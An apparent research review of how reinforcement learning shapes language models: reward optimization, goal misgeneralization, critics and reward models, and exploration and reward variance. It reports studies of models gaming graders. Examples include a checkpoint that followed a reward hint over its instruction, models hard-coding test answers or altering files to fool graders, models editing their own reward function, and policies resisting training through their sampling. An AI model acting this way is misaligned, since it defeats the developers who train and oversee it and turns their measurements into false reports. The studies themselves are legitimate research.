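The frozen network still learned which arm gave more reward within each episode. It beat two standard hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB, though not the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are averages over the best 5 of 100 training configurations. When the team removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

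In the same month, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) described a similar method, in which a slow algorithm trains the network's weights and a fast one runs in its activations. On new problems, the method performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees, and it also worked on an image-based navigation task.

These experiments refute the strong claim that model-free training cannot produce a system that pursues reward, but not Turner's narrower claim that such training doesn't produce one in general. The gambling problem encouraged the network to learn from reward because the network received its rewards as input and the better arm changed from episode to episode, so no fixed habit would have worked. In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes one response and never receives its score as input, and the same reward model scores every response, so fixed habits can do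 well.

Training for agents looks more like the gambling problem. A coding agent may run tests, read the results and try again within one episode, and different tasks have different graders. A policy that uses the context to work out what will pass has an advantage over one that always does the same thing.

Even the gambling network relied on an input that carried the reward, not on an internal copy of its training signal. If someone had fed it false numbers through that input after training, it would presumably have tried to maximize those instead. Wang and colleagues also stress that the inner algorithm can differ starkly from the one that trained it, and that its biases are suited to the family of tasks used in training. It may therefore pursue reward badly on an unfamiliar kind of task.

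### Language models already know about graders

Turner's robot has no reason to think about reward before training starts, but a language model has already read about reinforcement learning, exams and AI evaluations. In the terms used above, q is therefore above zero from the start. Turner mentioned in the 2022 essay that pretraining would change the starting point, but did not analyse how. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that a policy would start thinking about reward too late in training for it to become a main goal, and now considers reward optimization more likely.

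In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) counted how often the written reasoning of o3, a reasoning model, considered grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario it had been given. They tracked this during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Such reasoning became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In the alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on tests of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in one test such considerations became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

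The effect on behaviour was less clear. In a test where the model could misreport its own survey answers, it reasoned about a growing range of things the grader might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly on net. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across the training environments. A policy can talk about reward more without this reasoning determining what it does, although Højmark and colleagues found that changing a late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour.

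*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test close to the choice in Turner's definition. The prompt gives the model a direct instruction but hints that the grader will reward an odd number, which goes against the instruction. A checkpoint from late in the same kind of training followed the hint more often than an early one. The late checkpoint sometimes followed it even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. The model didn't follow the hint when its label was negative, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not just obeying any conspicuous hint. The released o3, which had further training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

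This is evidence that reinforcement learning can move a language model toward choosing reward over instructions. It does not show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the model did not choose reward reliably across all versions of the prompt and the test covers one artificial situation. The model may also have treated the hint as a clue to the real task. In the comments on the post, one person argued that a model with hidden long-term aims would probably avoid such an obvious hack, which suggests that this one cared about reward in the moment. The reply was that a model with such aims might expect no serious consequences from being caught, and that the motive remained unclear.

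### Reward hacking and pursuing reward

Language models now often find unintended solutions that score well, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model may write a program that returns the expected answer to each test without solving the general problem. Many readers took reward hacking as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, as the coding model does. In reward optimization, the model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input gets the highest possible score. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, while nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming. As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on increasingly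 serious exploits. When the model had a chance to edit its own reward function at the end, it did so in well under 1% of trials.

Specification gaming doesn't by itself show that a policy takes reward as its goal, because it can come from habit. If hard-coded answers passed the tests in training, the updates would have made hard-coding more common whether or not the model ever reasoned about its grader. Written reasoning about getting a high reward doesn't settle the question either. As Turner points out, the model may only mean doing the task well, may be imitating what it has read about AI, or may be pursuing reward as a means to something else.

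But the reply also makes the claim harder to refute. Under the 2022 definition, a policy that reliably chose the rewarded answer over the requested one would count as a reward optimizer, even if it never touched the reward function. Turner's more recent criteria for refuting the claim also require the system to try to influence the reward signal itself. A policy that models its grader and writes whatever that grader would score highest, without tampering, meets Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking but not Turner's newer criteria. After release there is usually no reward signal to tamper with, so this policy might behave like one that would tamper.

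Reward hacking, like over-optimization, is poor evidence that a policy has generalized differently from its grader. For example, when a policy hard-codes answers that pass the tests, the grader scores those answers highly.

### What the policy might have learned instead

Suppose that in training, users who stated a belief about science were always right. The reward model gave high scores to answers that agreed with them, and the policy learned to write such answers. Several different policies would have earned the same reward:

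| What the policy learned to do | When the user is right | On the seasons question |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | Agrees | Agrees |
| Say what is true | Agrees | Corrects |
| Satisfy a grader it believes likes agreement | Agrees | Agrees |
| Satisfy a grader it believes checks facts | Agrees | Corrects |

The last two policies both seek reward, but one of them is wrong about the grader. The reward model in the example scores agreement 0.2 higher on the seasons question, but a policy that never answered similar questions in training had no direct way to learn this. This is true whether Turner or the critics are right about the policy's goal, because neither view implies that training copies the reward model into the policy.

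The table could also include policies with other goals close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these goals are at least as plausible as reward itself. The update formula doesn't determine which of these policies a training run will produce, because they all earn the same scores on the training prompts. The result depends on what the base policy already tends to do, which patterns the network learns most easily, and which prompts it trains on.

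## Scoring and acting as separately learned skills

The rewards in a training run can fit several different policies and several different scoring models. When an actor and a scorer learn from the same rewards, each may learn its own proxy, a feature that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. The first demonstration used a video game in which researchers could move objects and see how the actor and the scorer responded.

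### An agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and moves past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

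The team then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, moving right had earned as much reward as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a policy keeps its skills on new inputs but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on, and so earns little of that reward. A policy that got stuck at the first obstacle would also earn little, but because it lacked capability. To distinguish the two failures, the team compares how probable the policy's path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a fixed rule with no goal. If reward is low and the path is more probable for the agent, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. *A Definition of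 Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

A policy that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on its training reward, unlike an over-optimized policy, which scores highly on it. In CoinRun, the game's reward rule plays the role of the reward model in RLHF. When the coin is moved, the rule still rewards reaching it, but the agent runs past it, so the policy has generalized differently from its reward.

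An agent can learn a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In another of the team's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although the spare keys were useless.

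In CoinRun, when the team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often at test time, and more randomization helped further. In those levels, an agent that ran to the end and missed the coin got no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise links goal misgeneralization to the rarity of training situations that separate a proxy from the true goal. Such a small amount of variation is not always enough. In a maze game, an agent that had learned to head for the top right corner kept using location as a proxy until the team had spread the target over quite a large region.

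### A critic that valued the wall

PPO also trains a critic, which in CoinRun predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position onward. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the team cautions that the coin may still have had some influence.

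To test whether the actor and the critic had learned the same proxy, the team made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to seek the wall, which the critic had learned to value.

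Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different patterns from the same experience. The two also need different information. The actor could earn full reward in training by heading right and getting past whatever was in the way, without any information about how far it had come. The critic needed that information to predict reward accurately, because an agent close to the end has fewer chances left to die.

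The critic was never trained on images from beyond the wall, so its lower predictions there are extrapolations and only weak evidence of a settled preference for walls. Still, the policy and the critic had plenty of opportunity to learn the same thing, because they shared one image-processing network and had separate layers only on top of it. In RLHF, the policy and the reward model share no weights during training, which leaves more room for them to differ.

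Later work supports the idea that acting and predicting reward draw on different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. With PPO on the family of games that includes CoinRun, the separate actor network carried 20% less information than the shared network about which training level it was in, while the separate critic network carried 35% more. Such information helps a network memorize particular levels, so the separate critic could rely more on details that don't transfer to new ones. The paper gives the example of a factory inspector who accepts or rejects parts. The inspector only needs to sort parts into the two groups to act well, but predicting the day's total reward also requires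 knowing how many parts are left.

### How a critic compares with a reward model

A critic and a reward model both output a number for a piece of text, and both are usually built from a language model. The reward model scores a finished response, while the critic estimates the future reward the current policy will receive from any point in the response. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that estimate also includes penalties such as the KL term. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas PPO updates the critic after every batch to keep up with the changing policy.

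In the earlier example about the seasons, the policy's average reward was 0.06, so, ignoring the KL penalty, an ideal critic would output 0.06 before the first word of the answer. If training raised the rate of agreement from 30% to 90%, the critic's output would rise to 0.18, but the reward model would still score agreement 0.2 and correction 0.

Developers often start the critic from the reward model's weights, although the two have different roles. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this made PPO fail on long mathematical reasoning. The reward model had learned to score only complete responses, and it gave lower scores to text that was further from complete. The critic started with the same bias, so its estimate rose as the response went on, even if the reasoning was no better than usual. PPO credited the policy with doing better than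 expected at each rise, and this false credit built up most for early tokens. The policy began to write shorter answers and its accuracy fell, although the automatic checker that supplied the reward was unlikely to favour any particular length. The team fixed this by first training the critic on responses from a fixed policy. Together with a change to how the final reward spreads back over earlier tokens, this raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

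Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic alongside a policy on mathematics problems, with an automatic checker marking each answer right or wrong. They then froze the critic and used its score as the reward. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, critics from late in this training run scored the right one higher about 84% of the time. But among attempts at the same problem that were all right or all wrong, the critic tended to give longer ones lower scores, a preference absent from the checker's marks. When the team rewarded a policy with the critic's raw score, the policy's responses became 73% shorter within 100 training steps.

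In that case the policy closely followed the scorer's bias toward shorter responses, because it could shorten its responses at any time and the scorer rewarded each shorter one. The team then corrected the score for length and converted it to pass or fail. A policy trained on this version averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for one trained on the checker.

### Two reward models from one language model

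CoinRun's critic is only a rough stand-in for a reward model. Experiments with language models allow a closer comparison between two reward models that differ only in how they produce a score. Both start from the same language model and are trained on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

An explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, has a linear head as its final layer. The head computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model is a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and used as a scorer. Its score is the implicit reward defined earlier.

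An implicit reward model can raise a response's score only by becoming more likely to write that response. Comparing it with an explicit reward model therefore shows how generalization changes when a network's scores depend on its probability of writing each response. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score (50% by chance).

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit one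 was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. They report that the implicit models' accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% on these other datasets, and by 7% at most.

The explicit model also did better in two further tests that isolated the type of shift. In one, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the training distribution but a different language model wrote the responses. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team trained the explicit models for one pass through the data and the implicit ones for two, at a lower learning rate.

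The gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter policy generate new responses, ranked them with one of the two reward models, and trained the policy on the rankings. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained with the implicit one.

More recently, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize which of several differently styled answers suits a particular request, such as one for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The gap persisted between two 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models with the same underlying network. The explicit reward model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO policy in 55.4%.

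### Meaning and wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to wording. They calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

change in score = η g × h(other) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

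Here h is the hidden state for a prompt and response, the dot is the dot product of two hidden states, and η is the step size. The factor g is always positive and is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The other response's score rises if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Since hidden states tend to encode meaning, training on one pair can also raise the scores of answers that make the same point as the preferred response in entirely different words.

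Training an implicit reward model on a pair of responses also changes the scores it gives other responses. The change in another response's score depends on how each token in that response compares with each token in the training pair. A token that matches one in the preferred response pushes the score up when the surrounding contexts are similar. A different token that would have fit equally well can push the score down, because alternative words compete for the same probability.

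For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30%, "Sure" 20% and "Nope" 10%. Training on a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" raises the logit of "Yes" (the number from which the model computes its probability) by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities become about 73%, 7%, 13% and 7%. "Sure" and "Nope" each lose a third of their probability, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". Training has strengthened the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" but did not change its preference between "Sure" and "Nope".

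Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for one-token responses with fixed hidden states. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50%, no matter how long it trains. The explicit model eventually ranks an unseen pair correctly if the direction that best separates preferred from rejected hidden states in training also separates that pair.

The effect was stronger in an experiment with full sentences. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the training data preferred four agreeing responses over four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. By learning to favour certain agreeing sentences, the implicit models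 had come to rank other agreeing sentences below disagreeing ones.

Ordinary preference data produced smaller and more mixed differences. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics, with no restriction on the hidden states. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
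| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models nearly always win on unfamiliar data. But their datasets covered chat, question answering and summaries, so the shifts they tested may have been closer to changes of wording than to a move from chat to code. The two studies also disagree about new pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues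 found almost no gap. The size of the gap evidently depends on the data and the training settings.

### Whether generating is simply harder than judging

Some researchers had suggested a simpler explanation for why implicit reward models would be worse judges than explicit ones. An explicit model only needs to learn to recognize good answers, while an implicit one seems to need to learn to produce them too, which is often harder.

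Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. With tilt strength β, an implicit model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of exp(βδ). With β = 2 and δ = 1, that factor is about 7. If the starting model produces a correct answer once in a billion tries, the trained model could score every correct response above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about seven times in a billion tries.

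One experiment tested whether models can learn to score answers without learning to produce them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one is generally believed to be very hard. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but the implicit models never produced a correct route.

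Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical explanations for the gap. An implicit model's score depends on the hidden states at every token, not only the last, and it subtracts the starting model's log-probability. Although they reject the hypothesis that the greater difficulty of generating causes the gap, they allow that it may be one reason why policies trained with DPO often perform worse than policies trained with RLHF.

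### From preference pairs to reinforcement learning

The implicit reward models in these studies learned from preference pairs, while an RLHF policy learns from its own responses, as scored by a reward model. The experiments therefore provide evidence about RLHF policies only by analogy.

Part of Razin and colleagues' analysis of implicit models also applies to policy-gradient training. Their formula describes how raising the log-probability of one response changes that of another, and policy-gradient updates change log-probabilities too. Under the same assumption of fixed hidden states, rewarding one wording of an answer could therefore make another wording less likely, even if the reward model would score both equally.

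On-policy sampling should counteract reliance on wording on the prompts used in training. If the policy starts to write "Sure", the reward model scores that response too, and a high score makes it more likely. A policy trained on fixed pairs gets no such correction. An RLHF policy also gets none on prompts unlike those in training, so reliance on wording could still make it diverge from its reward model. Testing this would require training a policy by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, then comparing the policy's implicit reward with the reward model's scores on paraphrased answers and new subjects.

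Chen and colleagues tested an RLHF policy's ranking using raw probabilities rather than implicit reward, so their test doesn't settle the matter. But they also found that early in preference training, while a model was still close to its starting point, its ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges preferred its answers moved together. Once the model had changed enough, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

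These accuracy figures also don't show which way a policy would differ from its reward model where raters are wrong. In most of these tests, a reward model is accurate if it reproduces the preferences in the data. Suppose the training comparisons favour answering a mistaken user with "You're right". An explicit reward model may extend that preference to every form of agreement, while a policy may mostly learn the phrase. On the seasons question, such a policy might correct the user, or it might agree in words that the reward model would score no higher than "You're right".

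## Which questions the reward model is asked during training

A reward model directly influences the policy only through the prompts and sampled responses it scores during training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks usually test reward models on other prompts and on other models' responses, so a benchmark score can be a misleading guide to how a reward model will perform in training.

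The policy can fail to learn the reward model's preference on the seasons question for several reasons. The training set may contain no prompts in which a user states a false belief. It may contain many, but if the policy agrees every time, the reward model never scores a correction. Or the policy may sometimes agree and sometimes correct the user, but the reward model scores the two answers almost equally, so the updates are tiny. In each case, the policy's behaviour depends on the base policy and on whatever carries over from training on other prompts.

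### Responses the policy never samples

Suppose the base policy shows some behaviour in 1 of every 100,000 responses. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

This chance is about 10% for 10,000 samples and over 99.99% for a million. If the behaviour can only occur on prompts with a false belief, only the samples on those prompts count. If such prompts make up 1% of the training set, a run of a million samples includes just 10,000 relevant ones, and the chance is again about 10%.

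Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the coverage coefficient to measure how well a base policy covers the responses an optimal policy would give. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the optimal policy's probability of a response to the base policy's. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base policy before a high-scoring one turns up by chance. For the earlier nonsense string, which the base policy writes once in a billion responses, the coefficient is about a billion.

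PPO explores passively, because it samples from the current policy and nothing in it promotes novelty. So does online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. On some problems, the number of scored responses online DPO needs is at least roughly the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(β × the maximum reward). Algorithms that deliberately look for informative responses can need far fewer scores. However, Foster and colleagues prove that, on the hardest problems, any algorithm in their framework must still draw roughly the same minimum number of samples from the model, even if only a few are scored. Their proof concerns a simple class of policies, in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features.

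A policy's own sampling helps determine what it learns, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines the possibility that a policy could alter its sampling to resist training.

### Why appearing once is not enough

PPO and similar algorithms limit how much the policy learns from each sample. In the usual clipped objective, a well-rewarded response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set factor, often about 1.2. Suppose a response starts at a probability of 1 in 100,000, and each appearance raises that probability by the full 20%. It needs 38 appearances to reach 1 in 100, which takes about 600,000 samples because the early appearances are so rare. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every appearance has its full effect and that no other update lowers the response's probability, although updates to similar responses could speed up the process.

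He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that rare responses often become no more likely even when they are rewarded. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so the grader never rewarded a wrong proof. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and sets each response's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. For the first 800 training problems, they compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. Training tended to raise the probability of proofs the model was already likely to write, but it almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones, even though they received the same reward.

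He and colleagues attribute this bias to the optimizer, because nothing in the objective favours common proofs. They countered it by reducing the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. They also used more update steps per batch and a heavier KL penalty. With all three changes, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 7,860 under the standard recipe.

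A policy is also unlikely to learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes if it rarely produces the responses that trigger them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judge mathematics answers against a reference and sometimes accept answers that contain no solution. For each of 14 patterns of such answers, they calculated its exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The starting policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In one training run from this policy, the patterns appeared 5 times in 76,800 samples, and the policy never began to exploit them.

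To study exploitation, the team first fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns more often. The policy then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. The policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern before exploitation took hold. That range may differ for other policies or run lengths, since the experiments used one policy of 1.5 billion parameters and runs of 300 steps.

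All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts. The policy's real attempts at these usually fail, so an empty answer that the grader accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. A flaw in the grader therefore affects training more on prompts where the policy rarely earns reward any other way.

Whether training exposes a flaw in a reward model also depends on the policy, so a flaw can stay hidden in one training run and emerge when developers use the same grader with a different base policy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a coding task, with a grader that a model could fool by altering the files instead of solving the puzzle. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the others on about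 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% cheated, and trained them again with the same grader. Two of these models now cheated in 80–90% of their answers at the peak, while two smaller ones stayed below 20% and Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated.

Rare responses matter little partly because they are seldom sampled, and partly because each response contributes to the average update in proportion to its current probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse an idealized learner that computes this average exactly over all possible responses, without sampling. They prove that for any fixed amount of training, if the reward model's errors affect only responses that are improbable enough at the start, the trained policy ends up almost the same as it would with correct scores. The result covers a simple class of policies on a single prompt. The probability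 below which errors have so little effect shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that barely affects a short run may eventually affect a longer one.

### Prompts that separate the goal from a proxy

Missing prompts can leave a policy with the wrong habit even if training goes almost perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this for policies that come close to the highest possible average reward. Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a training case distinguishing if following the proxy there can cost the policy reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing cases in training, and let ε be the shortfall in average reward that counts as near-optimal. The theorem then states:

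If α ≤ ε, some policy that follows the proxy everywhere is near-optimal in training.

The policy earns full reward on every non-distinguishing case and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average shortfall is at most α. The same policy can do badly if distinguishing cases are more common after release. If they make up 90% of cases and following the proxy loses at least 0.5 on each, the average shortfall is at least 0.45.

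Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts in which users state a belief, and the user is wrong in 50 of them. The reward is 1 for agreeing with a true belief or correcting a false one, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always agrees gets an average reward of 0.995. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, it may stop at this policy.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not which near-optimal policy a network would learn. A policy that corrects the 50 mistaken users would also be near-optimal. In the paper's maze experiments, training on a fixed mix of mazes produced proxy-following policies when distinguishing mazes were rare. Preventing this took about 10% distinguishing mazes in two of the three environments and about 1% in the third. The 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun lies between these thresholds.

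The proposed remedy is to change the training objective to minimax regret. A policy's regret on a case is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mix of cases to maximize that regret. In the example above, the adversary would choose only the 50 mistaken users, where the policy that always agrees has a regret of 1. A second theorem shows that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the highest possible average reward on every mix of the available cases, so doing well on common cases cannot make up for doing badly on rare ones.

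This guarantee assumes that developers can train on the distinguishing cases once the adversary finds them, and that the reward in those cases reliably favours the true goal. In RLHF, the second assumption fails wherever the reward model is rater-seeking. If the reward model favours agreement on the 50 prompts, minimax-regret training would push the policy toward agreeing there. Ordinary training might instead leave the policy telling those users the truth, because always telling the truth is near-optimal by the same argument as before. Under the theorem, then, a policy can fail to learn its reward model's errors as easily as its good judgements.

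In the maze experiments, regret-based methods usually succeeded with a smaller share of distinguishing mazes than ordinary training needed. The most advanced method, when it could calculate regret exactly, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But exact regret is rarely available, since it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. When the same method estimated regret from the policy's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

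*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Its method estimates regret on each prompt from the spread of reward model scores among the policy's responses, then generates variations on the prompts with the highest estimates. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 52.6% to 62.4% without additional human prompts.

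The method treats the reward model's scores as correct, so a broader set of prompts exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors as well as more of its good judgements. The method also cannot account for responses that the policy never samples. If the policy agrees with a mistaken user in every sample, the scores will be nearly equal and the estimated regret will be close to zero, even if the reward model would score a correction much higher.

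### Scores that barely differ

Even when the policy samples both answers, the reward model has to give them different scores. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If two answers' scores differ by g and the policy gives one of them with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p)g². In the seasons question, the scores differ by 0.2 and the policy agrees 30% of the time, so the reward variance is 0.0084.

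Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with responses from the base policy. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward that the score is meant to predict.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't guarantee enough variance. A reward model that scores the correction 0.001 above agreement is as accurate on that pair as one that scores it 1 above. If every prompt were like this, the first model's variance would be a million times smaller, and the lower bound on training time 100 times larger. In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training against a very inaccurate one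 can raise it quickly because that model gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

The most effective reward model also depends on the policy. With the same gap of 0.2, a policy that agrees half the time has a reward variance of 0.01, while one that agrees 99.9% of the time has a variance of 0.00004. A reward model that clearly separates the answers one policy tends to give may hardly separate the answers another policy tends to give. A third theorem shows that one reward model can be far better than another for one base policy and far worse for a different one.

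Some algorithms partly avoid the problem. GRPO usually divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 1 when a group contains both answers. This also magnifies meaningless differences, and it can't help when all the answers in a group are alike, which is common if the policy agrees 99.9% of the time, because only about 3% of groups of 32 then include a correction.

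Razin and colleagues used one large reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several others. One of these ranked every pair as the true reward did but kept the scores close together, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward even faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse through over-optimization, so accuracy still matters.

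A policy can also settle on answers that the reward model rates as only decent. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to a clear correction, 0.8 to a vague answer that avoids the issue, and −1 to agreement. If the base policy is often vague and seldom corrects, vague answers gain probability faster than corrections, because each answer gains in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. As vague answers take over, the average reward approaches 0.8 and corrections become even rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall this way for arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. In their simple model, the policy would reach the best answer sooner if the reward model wrongly gave the vague answer −1. They therefore class some reward errors as beneficial and others as harmful or benign.

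### Accuracy and usefulness in training

If coverage and variance matter this much, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons should be an unreliable guide to how well it trains a policy. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different data. One learned only from comparisons between the base policy's responses, and another only from comparisons in a public dataset. On the public dataset, the second was more accurate (76%, against 63% for the first), but on the policy's responses it was less accurate (59%, against 66%). Reward models like the second, with high accuracy on public data and low accuracy on the policy's responses, tended to train policies poorly.

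In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. One kind reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and the other gave only its choice. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies with these judges using online DPO, and had a separate, larger judge rate the policies by comparing their stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the less accurate judge reached the higher peak rating.

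Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. The final version of one reasoning judge was 82.3% accurate, but an earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy.

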